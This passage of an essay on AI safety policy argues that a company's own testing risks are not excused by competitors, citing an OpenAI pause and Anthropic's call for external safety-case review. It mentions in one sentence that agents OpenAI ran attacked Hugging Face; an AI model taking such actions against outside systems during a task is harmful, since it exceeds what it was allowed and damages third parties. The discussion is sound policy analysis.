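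OpenAI did not make this pause conditional on what its competitors did, and its reasons concerned its own models and research systems. The argument that someone else would do it anyway is weak for dangers that come from a company's own systems. If OpenAI had not run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, no competitor would have run those agents in its place. A competitor might have had a similar accident, but that risk would have been in addition to OpenAI's. A company that holds back can therefore reduce the danger from its own testing, even if it has no effect on the models that others release.

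OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. It did not say in the announcement whether the provision on competitors would change.

For dangers that do depend on everyone, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough. Regulators could eventually do this, and independent auditors could review developers' arguments sooner through voluntary schemes. If an effective rule prevents B from releasing the dangerous model, A can no longer say that B would release it anyway. But A could still point to a developer in a country without such a rule, which is one reason Anthropic wants governments to agree on similar standards.
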